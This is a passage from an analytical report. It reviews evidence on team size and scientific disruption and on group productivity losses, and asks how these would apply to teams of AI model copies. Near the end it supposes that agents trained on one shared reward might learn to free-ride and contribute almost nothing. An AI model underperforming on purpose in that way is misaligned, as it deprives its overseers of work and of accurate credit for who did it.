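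This comparison controls for the scientist but not for the project. A physicist might write up a speculative idea alone and join thirty colleagues to measure a quantity that everyone already considers important. The measurement paper would probably be less disruptive even if the physicist had done the work alone. The researchers acknowledge that their description of topics may miss such fine differences.

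Team size may also reflect how mature a line of research is. If a few people start a new line and larger groups join once it looks promising, small teams will write the early papers and large teams the later refinements, even if size has no effect on originality. Some of the study's own evidence fits this account. Wu and colleagues followed 2,640 highly cited papers by teams of up to three people that had gone unnoticed at first, and found that large teams supplied a growing share of the citations to those papers. But the average number of authors on a paper rose from 2 to 5.5 between 1954 and 2014, so large teams would have supplied a growing share of citations to almost any older paper.

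Other checks make some simpler explanations unlikely. The researchers used the presence of figures to roughly separate empirical papers from theoretical ones, and disruption fell with team size in both groups. It also fell among review articles, which have no experiments to staff. In 86% of the 10,907 journals they examined, larger teams published less disruptive papers. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, list thirteen such checks from the 2019 study, including removing self-citations and varying the period over which later citations count. Together these checks make a strong case for the correlation, but they don't show that size itself makes the difference, because none of them assigns similar projects to teams of different sizes.

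### Older and less popular sources

Wu and colleagues propose that small and large teams search past work differently, with small teams more often building on older, less popular ideas and large teams on recent, well-known results. They measured the average age of each work's references and how many citations those references had. In all three collections, the references became newer and more popular as team size increased.

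On average, the references of larger teams were only modestly younger. For papers published in 2010, the age of references was roughly proportional to *m*^−0.07, where *m* is the number of authors, which implies that a ten-author paper's references are about 15% younger than a solo paper's. As with disruption, the difference was larger at the extreme, where 7.2% of solo papers but only 1.6% of ten-author papers were among the 5% with the oldest references.

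Large teams probably neglect old work because of how they choose which ideas to pursue, not because they don't know about it. Wu and colleagues point out in the 2017 version that a larger team cannot know less of the older literature than a small one, since its members cover more areas. In a team of ten, one member may know a forgotten paper from the 1970s, but the other nine would have to agree to build a project on it, whereas all ten already know last year's most-cited result.

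The link between old sources and disruption comes partly from how the score is calculated. If a paper's references are obscure, few later papers cite them without also citing the paper, so *n*ₖ is small. In the earlier table, reducing *n*ₖ from 120 to 20 raised the score from 0.2 to 0.4, although the paper's own citations stayed the same. In the essay *Small Teams Think Deep*, lead author Lingfei Wu describes a disruptive paper as one that outshines its references, which is easier if the references are dim. Wu writes that this picture led the researchers to predict, before they found the pattern in the data, that small teams would cite older, less visible work. But because the prediction follows partly from how the index works, confirming it is weak evidence that searching old literature produces new ideas.

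The timing of citations offers some separate support. Wu and colleagues scored papers on how long they received little attention before a burst of citations. On average, papers by one or two authors ranked twice as high on this measure as papers by ten. This fits the idea that large teams work on problems that many others already follow, while readers need longer to see the use of an unfamiliar approach. Early citation counts will therefore tend to undervalue small teams.

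The researchers also measured originality by whether a paper's references combined journals that authors seldom cite together, such as a journal of ecology and one of finance. These unusual combinations became slightly more common as teams grew to about ten people, then fell sharply to below the level for solo authors. Teams of moderate size thus seem better at connecting distant fields, although single authors write more of the papers that displace earlier work.

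### Small teams with government funding

Wu and colleagues found that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large teams, which suggests that small size alone does not make research disruptive. They examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 whose authors acknowledged support from major government funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. They compared these with 5.3 million papers from the same journals and years that listed no funding. The funded papers had an average disruption score of −0.0024, in the bottom 31% of all papers from the period.

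The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, scientists may write safe proposals because they expect such reviewers, or a team that has promised particular results may feel bound to deliver them even when something more interesting turns up. In all three cases, the conditions attached to the money remove small teams' advantage. This supports the idea that incentives explain at least part of the original pattern, since large teams nearly always depend on funders and small ones often do not.

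The database recorded funding for only 15% of papers in 2008 and 56% in 2014, so the "unfunded" group probably includes many papers that did have funding. Such errors would normally make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one. A more serious problem is that agencies may pick projects that would have developed existing work anyway, and the researchers did not compare the same project with and without a grant. Their citation data also ended in 2014, so even the oldest of these papers had only ten years to gather citations.

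In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, another co-author of the study, advises funders to behave like venture capitalists and support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", most of which will fail. The funding result suggests that making teams small is not enough on its own. An AI laboratory could divide its copies into groups of three and still get mostly work that develops existing ideas if it gave computing time only to projects with a high chance of success.

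### Computer science and very large groups

The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were computer science and engineering, the fields closest to AI research. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their database of papers, which covers only journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences. Very large teams were also rare in the journals it covers. In artificial intelligence, fewer than 1% of articles had more than six authors.

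Better coverage might reveal the usual decline, but a study using a broader source of papers suggests that the exception could be real. In *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers*, Li, Livan and Righi (2025) used a collection of nearly 5 million computer science papers drawn from several databases. They identified the year in which each of 27,641 computer scientists published their most disruptive paper, and measured the average disruption of everything the person published that year. Computer scientists who had more coauthors that year reached a higher peak. Among 34,526 physicists, having more coauthors was not associated with a higher peak.

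Li and colleagues did not test the 2019 finding directly. They looked only at the best year of people with careers of at least 20 years, so their result might not hold for an ordinary paper. It is still a reason not to assume that AI research follows the pattern found in biology or medicine. Software projects are closer to AI work than most journal articles are, and they did show the decline, but so many of them had the maximum score that this evidence is hard to interpret.

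Another difficulty is that teams of ten or fewer produced 98% of the papers and 99% of the patents and software projects. The 70-point fall for papers as teams grow from 1 to 50 authors therefore relies heavily on the remaining 2%. That is still several hundred thousand papers, but many of them probably come from unusual kinds of project, such as particle physics experiments and large clinical trials. We can learn very little from these data about groups of ten thousand.

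It is also unclear what would count as a team when AI does the research. The study measured team size by the number of listed authors. A scientist who directs a hundred agents and publishes alone would have a team size of one, even if coordinating those agents involved all the compromises of a large group. An author list also doesn't show who chose the question and who carried out instructions, which may matter as much for agents as for people.

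Finally, the study compares finished works and does not measure how much of the researchers' time they took. Suppose that ten scientists each write one solo paper a year. At the rates Wu and colleagues found, they would produce an average of 0.86 highly disruptive papers a year between them. If the same ten worked as one team and wrote one paper a year, they would average 0.014, and would need to write about 61 papers a year to match what they had done separately. This comparison assumes that a ten-author paper takes as much of each author's time as a solo paper, but it may take each of them only a few weeks. Some projects are also impossible for one person in any amount of time. Without knowing how long each kind of paper takes, and whether the ten could have done the same research alone, we cannot work out how many disruptive results a laboratory would gain by splitting up its teams.

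## The dispute over whether large teams are really less disruptive

A paper's disruption score can fall just because it lists more references. In the earlier example with a score of 0.2, 60 later papers cite only the original paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only its references. Suppose the same paper had a longer reference list, and 15 of the 60 also cite one of the added references. Those 15 now count as citing both. Other papers that cite the added references increase the references-only group from 120 to 420. The score becomes (45 − 35) / 500 = 0.02, a tenth of its former value, although the same 80 papers cite the original paper.

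The extra references lower the score in two ways. They move papers into the "cites both" group, which reduces the numerator and can make it negative. They also enlarge the references-only group, which increases the denominator and pulls the score toward zero, whether it is positive or negative. A single famous reference can be enough to enlarge that group this much. Leibel and Bornmann's review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), had already identified the number of references and their popularity as possible sources of bias.

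If large teams write longer reference lists, they will score lower on disruptiveness than small teams even when their work is just as original. Critics argue that this accounts for most or all of the team-size finding, but Lingfei Wu and several coauthors have defended the finding.

### Citation inflation

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, trace the problem to the growth of science. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, and the total number of citations in the scientific literature doubles about every 14 years. Teams grew over the same period, so when a study pools papers from different decades, the effect of longer reference lists can look like an effect of larger teams. They object, for example, to Wu's group comparing Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which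 scores 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scores −0.017. The genome paper has more than 200 authors to the DNA paper's 2, but it also has 452 references to the DNA paper's 6.

A partial test became possible in 2011, when the journal *PNAS* introduced PNAS Plus, a longer, online-only format with the same review process. Petersen and colleagues compared 18,644 articles published in the two formats from 2011 to 2015. Team sizes and citation counts were similar, but PNAS Plus articles averaged 57 references instead of 41, and their scores were slightly closer to zero. The difference in reference counts accounted for the whole difference in scores. This supports the claim that longer reference lists compress scores. The test ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so it can't show whether longer lists also make work look more developing.

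Petersen and colleagues then analyzed 7.8 million articles published between 1995 and 2015 in 1,000 prominent journals, adjusting for reference count, citations, journal and year. Disruption now rose slightly with team size, and papers with 25 authors scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with 2. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen 25-author paper would score higher than a randomly chosen 2-author paper about 52.5% of the time. They consider a difference this small to be noise, and argue that Wu and colleagues made similarly small differences look large by converting scores to percentiles.

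### How long to count citations

Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication. In their 2025 reply, Lin and colleagues argued that this is unfair to small teams, whose papers often take longer to attract attention. They ran the same regression on papers from six years, counting citations up to 2020. They reproduced the positive slope for papers from 2015, which had five years of citations, but the slope was negative for papers with 10, 20 and 25 years of citations.

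Papers from 1995 and 2015 differ in other ways, so the researchers also compared a short and a long window for the same 676,831 papers from 2005. The sign of the slope again depended on the window. A second regression that allowed nonlinear effects of reference count and citations gave the same result. This is a good answer to Petersen's five-year estimate. It also suggests that longer reference lists don't fully explain the original finding, since the negative slope reappeared with reference count held constant.

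But both sides also held the number of citations constant, which makes their slopes hard to interpret. Papers collect citations after publication, and those citations are part of the formula for the disruption index. If large teams' papers attract more citations, comparing equally cited papers means comparing a typical large-team paper with an unusually successful small-team paper, which could create or hide a difference in disruption.

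### Making the reference lists equal

In October 2026, Huang and Xie instead restricted their analysis to 47 million papers with at least five recorded references and at least one citation. This excludes papers with no recorded references, which get a disruption score of 1 as soon as anyone cites them, even if the database has lost their reference lists. According to INSEAD, critics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel raised this problem in a parallel dispute over whether papers and patents have become less disruptive over time. Huang and Xie still found that disruptiveness declined with team size, so papers with missing reference lists cannot be the main reason for the decline.

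The average score fell steeply as reference lists grew, became negative at about 11 references and leveled off at about 30. To see how much of this decline came from the formula, Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received almost unchanged. Shuffling removes any information about which papers displaced which, yet the score still fell by 0.0141 as reference lists grew, compared with 0.0165 in the real data. The two declines are less alike than these figures suggest. After shuffling, hardly any later papers cite both a work and its references, so the score can only shrink toward zero from above, whereas in the real data it becomes negative.

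Larger teams don't always write longer reference lists, either. In the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 references, papers with four authors 34.7, and those with ten or more 43.1. In the 1970s, solo papers averaged 20.6 references and papers with ten or more authors only 18.5. But very short lists are more common among solo papers, and the index is most sensitive to reference count when lists are short. A few very long lists can give a group a high average even if many of its papers have only five or ten references.

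Huang and Xie therefore left the solo papers unchanged and deleted references at random from the papers of larger teams until every group had the same distribution of reference counts. Then they recalculated the standard index. For papers published before 1990, they tried citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years and one with no limit. At every window, disruption fell with team size before the deletion and rose with it afterward.

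This reversal is large, but the method may overcorrect. Authors who have room for only ten references will usually keep the ten most relevant, which later authors are also likely to cite. Ten references chosen at random from a list of thirty will leave out most of those. Some later papers that counted as citing both the work and its references will then count as citing only the work, which raises its disruption score. Only larger teams' papers have references deleted, so the procedure could make them look more disruptive than solo papers that had ten references to begin with. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores mechanically and changes which sources remain, and they describe the procedure as a diagnostic test rather than an estimate of a causal effect.

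A more informative approach is to compare papers whose reference lists were actually the same length. When Huang and Xie plotted scores this way, the differences between team sizes were much smaller than the differences between short and long lists. Reference count therefore accounts for much more of the variation in the index than team size does, whether the remaining effect of team size is positive or negative.

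### The one-reference index

Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, the one-reference disruption index. It applies the original formula as if the paper had only one reference, repeats this for references chosen at random, and averages the results. Each calculation counts only later papers that cite the paper or that one reference, so a longer reference list does not automatically lower the score.

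On this index, average disruption rose with team size, from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The increase appeared in the health, life, physical and social sciences and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. It is modest compared with the standard deviation across papers, which is about 0.15. A caption in the supplement gives the increase as only 0.019, about a third of the figure in the main text.

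Huang and Xie checked whether the new index measures disruption better by testing how well it identified papers that experts had honored. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an index ranks a randomly chosen honored paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the AUC for a paper's reference count alone.

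| Honored papers | Number | Standard index | One-reference index | Reference count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

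The new index does far better on all six lists, but this may be largely because it gives more-cited papers higher scores. Suppose a paper has *C* citations, one of its references has *R*, and *B* later papers cite both. The score for that reference is (*C* − 2*B*) / (*C* + *R* − *B*). When *B* is small, this is close to *C* / (*C* + *R*), which mainly measures whether the paper is cited more than its reference.

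Suppose a new work cites a reference that has 1,000 citations, and 90% of the papers citing the new work don't cite that reference. The new work's disruption score is 0.65 if it has 3,000 citations and 0.07 if it has 100. The 90% share is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the new work's citation count.

Honored papers are usually highly cited, while Huang and Xie's comparison group was some 41 million other papers, many of them with few citations. Any measure that partly counts citations would separate the two groups well. The supplement rules out reference count as a rival explanation but does not test citation count. A fairer test would compare honored papers with others that had as many citations. The same problem affects the team-size result, because large teams' papers are cited somewhat more on average.

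Huang and Xie distinguish citation impact from disruption, and they acknowledge that honors can reflect influence or award conventions. They also caution that the link with team size may come from the choice of topic, better resources or who decides to collaborate, so it does not show the effect of adding an author to a paper. Their figures leave out uncited papers, which make up 39% of solo papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors, so the solo average describes the more successful part of solo research.

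### Developing work that looks disruptive

On October 21, 2026, Lin, Yang and Wu replied that the new index classifies developing work as disruptive. The earlier example shows how this can happen. Twenty later papers cite only the work, 60 cite it with at least one of its references, and 120 cite only the references, so the standard score is −0.2. Suppose the work has 20 references, each of the 60 papers cites three of them, each of the 120 papers cites one, and the citations are spread evenly. Then for each reference, 71 later papers cite the work without it, 9 cite both, and 6 cite only the reference, so the one-reference score is (71 − 9) / 86 = 0.72.

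Three-quarters of the papers that cite this work also cite something it built on, yet the new index rates it as highly disruptive. The standard index depends on whether later authors cite any of the work's sources. The new one is calculated for each source separately, and later authors rarely cite any particular source. Longer reference lists make the problem worse. If the work had 40 references and twice as many papers in the references-only group, but the 60 papers still cited three references each, the one-reference score would rise to 0.83.

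Lin and colleagues conclude that the new index brings back the sensitivity to reference count that it was meant to remove. Huang and Xie had already reported that the average one-reference score increases with reference count over much of the range, though they suggest that papers with longer reference lists may relate to their sources differently. If part of the increase is mechanical, the new index favors teams that write longer lists, just as the standard index penalizes them.

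The reply goes too far in the other direction by claiming that the standard index shows no evidence of a systematic dependence on reference count. Earlier work by the same group offers a more limited defense. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that a paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40% of all citations to the paper's references, so adding one more obscure reference makes little difference to the references-only group. But a longer reference list is more likely to include a famous work, and even an obscure addition can move a later paper from the group citing only the original paper to the group citing both that paper and its references.

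The most important result in the 2026 reply is that larger teams remained more likely to produce strongly developing work after Lin and colleagues controlled for reference count. This supports the half of the original claim about large teams, but it doesn't show that small teams are more likely to produce strongly disruptive work once their shorter reference lists are taken into account.

### Why the Nobel Prize evidence conflicts

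Both sides use Nobel Prize papers as evidence, but they compare them with different things.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2020) matched each Nobel-prize-winning paper with another from the same journal issue and found that the prize papers were significantly more highly cited but not more disruptive. *Revisiting the disruptive index*, which covers laureates from 1900 to 2016, also found that prize papers were not necessarily more disruptive than benchmark papers from the same year.

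| Study | Nobel papers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 877 | A control group | Average standard score of 0.1, far above that of a typical paper |
| Wei and colleagues | 557 | Papers in the same journal issues | More cited but not more disruptive |
| Huang and Xie | 468 | About 41 million other papers | AUC of 0.73 on the standard index and 0.98 on the new one |

Prize papers can have a high average score and still rank unimpressively because their scores tend to be far from zero in both directions. Lin and colleagues approximate a paper's score as the product of two factors. The first depends on how many later papers cite it alone and how many cite it with its references. The second grows with the paper's citations relative to those of its most-cited reference. A typical paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, so the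 second factor is tiny. If 40% of the papers citing such a paper cite it alone and 60% cite it with its references, it scores about −0.0007. A famous paper with the same split, and as many citations as its most-cited reference, scores about −0.06.

A famous paper, such as Ketterle's on the sodium condensate, can therefore rank below millions of ordinary ones. This also helps explain why the standard index has an AUC of only 0.26 for *Science* breakthroughs, which suggests that most of them score below the near-zero values of ordinary papers. Whether that is a failure of the index depends on whether we expect a celebrated paper to displace its predecessors. Many celebrated results confirm or complete earlier work.

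The detection of gravitational waves, which won the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics, was reported in a paper with more than 1,000 authors. James Evans told The Conversation that it "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history", because it tested a prediction Einstein had made a century earlier. Huang and Xie think the size of prize-winning teams suggests that large teams make breakthroughs, whereas Evans thinks such a prize can reward a large team for developing one person's idea.

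A few giant collaborations could also skew Huang and Xie's comparison of team sizes, which found an average of 6.45 authors for prize papers and 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. Adding one paper with 1,000 authors to 468 others raises the average by about two. Comparing medians would better show the size of a typical prize-winning team.

The studies also conflict on how team size relates to disruption among the prize papers. The University of Chicago reports that disruption fell as team size grew in Wu and colleagues' set of Nobel papers. Wei and colleagues found that their results did not fit the usual negative relationship between disruption and the number of authors or references. With only a few hundred papers spread over a century, either result could depend heavily on which papers the researchers included.

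### Other ways to measure new ideas

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring originality without the disruption index. In *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, Lin and Wu (2023) used two measures that don't rely on reference lists. They counted a paper as original if its title was the first to use a term from a large catalog of scientific concepts, and a patent as original if it was the first to use a technology code in the patent classification.

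Among about 88 million papers, the chance of introducing a concept was highest for teams of two and fell as teams grew, but the correlation with team size was only −0.002. About 4.7 papers in every thousand introduced a concept. If small teams had written half the papers and large teams the other half, a correlation that weak would mean about 4.8 new concepts per thousand papers from small teams and 4.6 from large ones. Even this difference may partly reflect when the papers were written. They date from 1800 to 2020, Lin and Wu report no adjustment for year, and early authors worked in smaller teams and at a time when fewer concepts had been named.

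The correlation was −0.03 for about 6.6 million patents, of which 1.9% introduced a new code. The same hypothetical split would give about 23 new codes per thousand patents from small teams and 15 from large ones. That difference would matter to a company choosing how to organize its inventors, but it is only a correlation, and small and large teams may work on different technologies.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used machine learning to give each paper two positions in the citation network, one based on the work before it and one on the work after it. Their measure rates a paper as more disruptive the farther apart these positions are. They developed it partly because the standard index can give conflicting scores to two papers that report the same discovery at the same time. It also distinguished Nobel Prize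 papers better than the standard index did. Dissatisfaction with that index therefore extends beyond people who doubt the team-size finding.

Zheng and Hou's *Synergy, not size* (2025) keeps the disruption index but proposes a different explanation for large teams' lower scores. The study covers more than 14 million papers in 19 fields and gives each team a "synergy factor", meant to represent the benefits of collaboration minus its costs. The factor is highest for medium-sized teams in physics and for single authors in philosophy. According to the study, synergy accounts for 75% of the relationship between teams and disruption.

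The evidence doesn't show that well-organized large teams can escape the decline. The synergy factor assigns a value to each team size within a field. Two teams of five in the same field and period get the same value however well they work together, so the analysis cannot separate teamwork from size. Even with the factor held constant, team size had a statistically significant relationship with disruption in 18 of the 19 fields.

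The study's results on team members are more useful. Papers with an author who had an exceptionally disruptive record scored about 0.015 higher than similar papers without one, and papers with a highly cited author scored about 0.015 lower. The 2017 version of Wu and colleagues' study estimated that each additional author lowers the score by about 0.00027. Who is on a team may therefore matter much more than whether it has five members or ten. Some of the difference between authors could again come from citation habits, since a scientist who always writes short reference lists will tend to have consistently high scores.

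### What remains of the claim for papers

Both sides agree that large teams' papers score lower on the standard disruption index. It is much less clear that they are less disruptive in any sense that should matter to a research manager. Once reference counts are taken into account, the average relationship between team size and disruptiveness is negative in some analyses and positive in others, and each method has a flaw that could produce the sign of its result. The effect is also small wherever its reported size can be compared with the ordinary variation between papers.

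It is still uncertain whether solo papers are six times as likely as ten-author papers to rank among the most disruptive 5%. Short reference lists make extreme scores easier to reach, so the true ratio may be much lower, but Huang and Xie compared average scores and did not recalculate it. The criticism does not affect the findings that small teams cite older work and wait longer for recognition, because those findings do not depend on the disruption index.

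The dispute also matters for using the index to evaluate research by AI, because a laboratory could change the scores of its agents' papers just by telling the agents to cite more or fewer works.

### What remains for patents and software

The patent result uses the same formula as the result for papers, so it has the same weakness. Huang and Xie studied only scientific publications, however, so we don't know from their work how much of the decline with team size would remain if small and large teams cited equal numbers of earlier patents. Patent data can also be incomplete. According to Petersen and colleagues, Macher and others found that the data used to claim that patents have become less disruptive over time lacked many citations, and that restoring them removed much of that decline. The team-size result also depends on whether one counts citations made by applicants or by examiners.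 Lin and Wu's count of new technology codes gives it some independent support, which makes the case for small teams somewhat stronger for patents than for papers.

The software result may be the most vulnerable to the reference-count problem. Wu and colleagues counted copying by any of a project's main contributors as a citation, so larger teams will tend to have longer lists of sources even if each person behaves the same way. If each contributor independently has a 30% chance of copying something, a project with one contributor has a 70% chance of having no sources, while a project with ten has about a 3% chance.

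A project with no sources gets the maximum score once someone copies it, so under these assumptions small teams would reach the maximum far more often than large ones, even if their software were no more original. A useful test would compare projects of different team sizes that had copied the same number of other projects. Without that comparison, the software data provide little evidence that larger programming teams are less disruptive.

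## Why human groups lose output and ideas, and which causes copies would share

Repositories and citation records show what teams of different sizes produce, but people choose their own teams and projects, so these records mix several causes together. Psychologists can separate the causes by assigning people to groups at random, giving every group the same task and changing one condition at a time. Most of these experiments are short and use simple tasks. For each cause, we can then ask whether copies of an AI have the trait it depends on.

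### Training newcomers

Training has the least experimental evidence of Brooks's three costs. None of the experiments cited here adds newcomers to a team partway through a job. The closest, *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020), compares pairs with individuals on image-classification tasks. On the complex task of identifying species, pairs with mixed training improved their accuracy more than pairs or individuals with only general training. On simpler tasks, people classified the images correctly with or without special training, though the training still made them more productive. This suggests that untrained newcomers hold a team back most when the work is hard.

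A new copy already has the general skills it needs and can learn about a project by reading the notes and code, so no experienced member has to stop work to teach it. If the reading takes 50,000 tokens, that is about a tenth of the 500,000 or so that Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's day of work, whereas the newcomers in Brooks's example needed a month.

A new copy that starts with an existing copy's context understands the project just as well, but it also inherits any mistaken assumptions. After a day on different tasks, each copy knows things the other doesn't, and they have to brief each other as human colleagues would.

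### Communication and waiting

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 258 people to 47 teams of 1 to 32 members. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage they described. Members shared a map, a table of events and chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organize themselves. The researchers scored each map on how many of 49 known events it included and how many of its entries were correct.

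Scores rose with the total hours a team worked, up to the largest teams. Each extra hour seemed to add less than the one before, though this slowdown was not statistically significant. Many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that a smaller team would have done better, but the scores do not support that claim. Mao and colleagues point out that Brooks's law might have suggested that scores would fall. However, the members of each team started together, so the teams never had to absorb newcomers late in a project.

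The researchers also merged the maps of people who had worked alone, to see what the same number of workers would produce without any contact. These pools generally beat real teams when there were few workers, but the pools' scores peaked at about eight hours of total work and then declined. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams of 16 or more scored 0.535 on average, compared with 0.348 for pools of similar size.

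The pools found more of the real events than the teams did, but they also accumulated everyone's mistakes, whereas team members could correct one another's entries. Such correction is a real advantage of working together, but the researchers put the pools at a disadvantage by accepting every entry from every member. Requiring two people to report each event, or having an editor check the merged map, might have removed many of the errors. The evidence on large groups is also thin, with only eight teams of 16 or more and 18 people who worked alone.

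Whether a group outperforms individuals may depend on the task's complexity. Almaatouq, Alsobay, Yin and Watts asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms, taking into account preferences and rules such as keeping two students apart. Participants worked alone first and then in teams, on the platform described in *Empirica*. The researchers made the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on the complex versions but not on the simple ones. The teams' solutions got worse as the task grew more complex, but their gain in speed more than made up for it.

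*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with 85 participants and found the opposite, with groups of three doing better than individuals on simple versions and worse on complex ones. These groups could see and hear each other, while the earlier ones had only text chat. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the 2026 study scored the quality of solutions, which had also declined in the earlier teams as the task became more complex. And with only seven groups at each level of difficulty, about half the planned number, its result could easily be due to chance.

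Large groups are not always slow in real science, either. Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *Speed and impact of team science during urgent societal events*, looked at how soon papers appeared after the release of ChatGPT, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center. The researchers, who included advocates of both large and small teams, all expected large teams to be slower. In this pilot analysis, larger teams published slightly sooner, up to about 49 authors, a size fewer than 1% of the papers reached. But a publication date does not show when a team began work, and large teams may have had money, staff or data ready when the event occurred.

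Copies can exchange messages faster than people and don't have to find a time to meet. Like people, though, they still have to read what the others write and wait for training runs. If every agent posts a 200-token note each hour and reads everyone else's, each agent in a group of ten reads 1,800 tokens an hour. In a group of a thousand, it reads about 200,000, or 1.6 million over eight hours, which is more than three times what Chan and colleagues allow for a whole day of research. Summaries and a good division of labor would reduce this reading a great deal, as they do for people, but somebody has to decide what to leave out.

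### Reduced effort

Max Ringelmann asked workers to pull on a rope, alone and in groups. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three together with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979, *Many Hands Make Light the Work*). The group of eight pulled with 49% of the force its members could have exerted separately, a loss psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. The members may have tried less hard, or they may have pulled at different moments and in slightly different directions.

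Ingham and colleagues separated these explanations by blindfolding people and letting them believe that others were pulling with them. People pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, and at about 85% when they thought they had two to six. Since they were actually pulling alone, poor coordination could not explain the drop.

Latane and colleagues used a similar trick with 36 male students, who shouted as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting. The table shows how much sound each person made, as a share of what he made when he knew he was alone.

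| Group size | Actually shouting together | Shouting alone but believing in a group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 6 | 36% | 74% |

In groups of six, output per person fell by 64 percentage points. Reduced effort, or social loafing, accounted for 26 of these points. The other 38 came from imperfect coordination, including sound waves that partly cancelled each other.

Latane and colleagues suggest that people loaf because nobody can tell who contributed what. If a group of *n* shares the reward equally, each member gets only 1/*n* of the benefit of working harder. But better incentives may not eliminate loafing. In the typhoon experiment, pay depended on both the team's score and the person's own active time, yet effort per person was about 30% lower in the largest teams than among people working alone. Members of large teams also spent less time on the demanding work of classifying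 events and more on discarding irrelevant messages. Some of this may reflect a shortage of work, since one team of 32 had gone through all the messages before the hour was up.

How much a copy works depends on its training, its instructions and the computing power it receives, not on fatigue or whether its share of the pay justifies the effort. A laboratory could still recreate free-riding if it trained a hundred agents on a single shared reward. Each agent's actions would have little effect on the reward, so some might learn to contribute almost nothing. Scoring the agents separately would help if the laboratory could tell which of them improved the result.

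### Blocked ideas

Groups also lose ideas when members have to take turns speaking. The evidence comes from brainstorming, in which people try to produce as many ideas as possible without criticizing any of them. Its inventor, Alex Osborn, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compared the ideas produced by groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone, counting each distinct idea once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four experiments found no difference, and all four used groups of two.

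Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. In one, groups of four schoolboys who knew the researchers would assess them individually produced an average of 32 ideas together, while four boys working separately produced 84. When the researchers said they would assess only the combined output, the averages fell to 24 and 65. Loafing therefore had some effect, but working together rather than separately made a much larger difference. Under individual assessment, the boys working separately also had more good ideas, 13 compared with 3, though the average quality of an idea was about the same.

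In the last experiment, 60 students suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some of them sat in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another member of their group was talking. The researchers told some of these students to speak only when nobody else was speaking, and others to ignore the lights.

| Arrangement | Had to take turns | Heard the others | Distinct ideas per four people |
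|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms | No | No | 103 |
| Individuals | No | No | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas, even for people who could not hear anyone else. Each arrangement had only three sets of four people, but the difference was statistically significant. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so they had not run out of time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx propose in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and stating it interrupts the search for more ideas. They tested this by simulating such delays for individuals at computers.

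Copies don't have this problem, because they can all write at the same time. But working separately helps them less. Pooling four people's ideas works well because people think of different things. Suppose each person names 30 ideas at random from 1,000 that people like them might have. Four people would produce about 115 distinct ideas, and a hundred people about 950. If copies of one model can think of only 60 ideas in total, four copies naming 30 each would produce about 56, and no number of copies would produce more than 60. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured this kind of overlap among language models.

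### Conformity and well-connected networks

People may hold back ideas because they fear what others will think. Diehl and Stroebe tested this by telling students working alone that judges were listening or that psychology classes would watch a recording. Students who suggested ways to improve life in the suburbs averaged 63 ideas without an audience, 31 when told about the judges and 37 when told about the classes. In a later experiment, however, this fear did not explain why groups did worse than individuals. A copy need not worry about its reputation among its colleagues, but training that rewards agreement could still make it reluctant to object.

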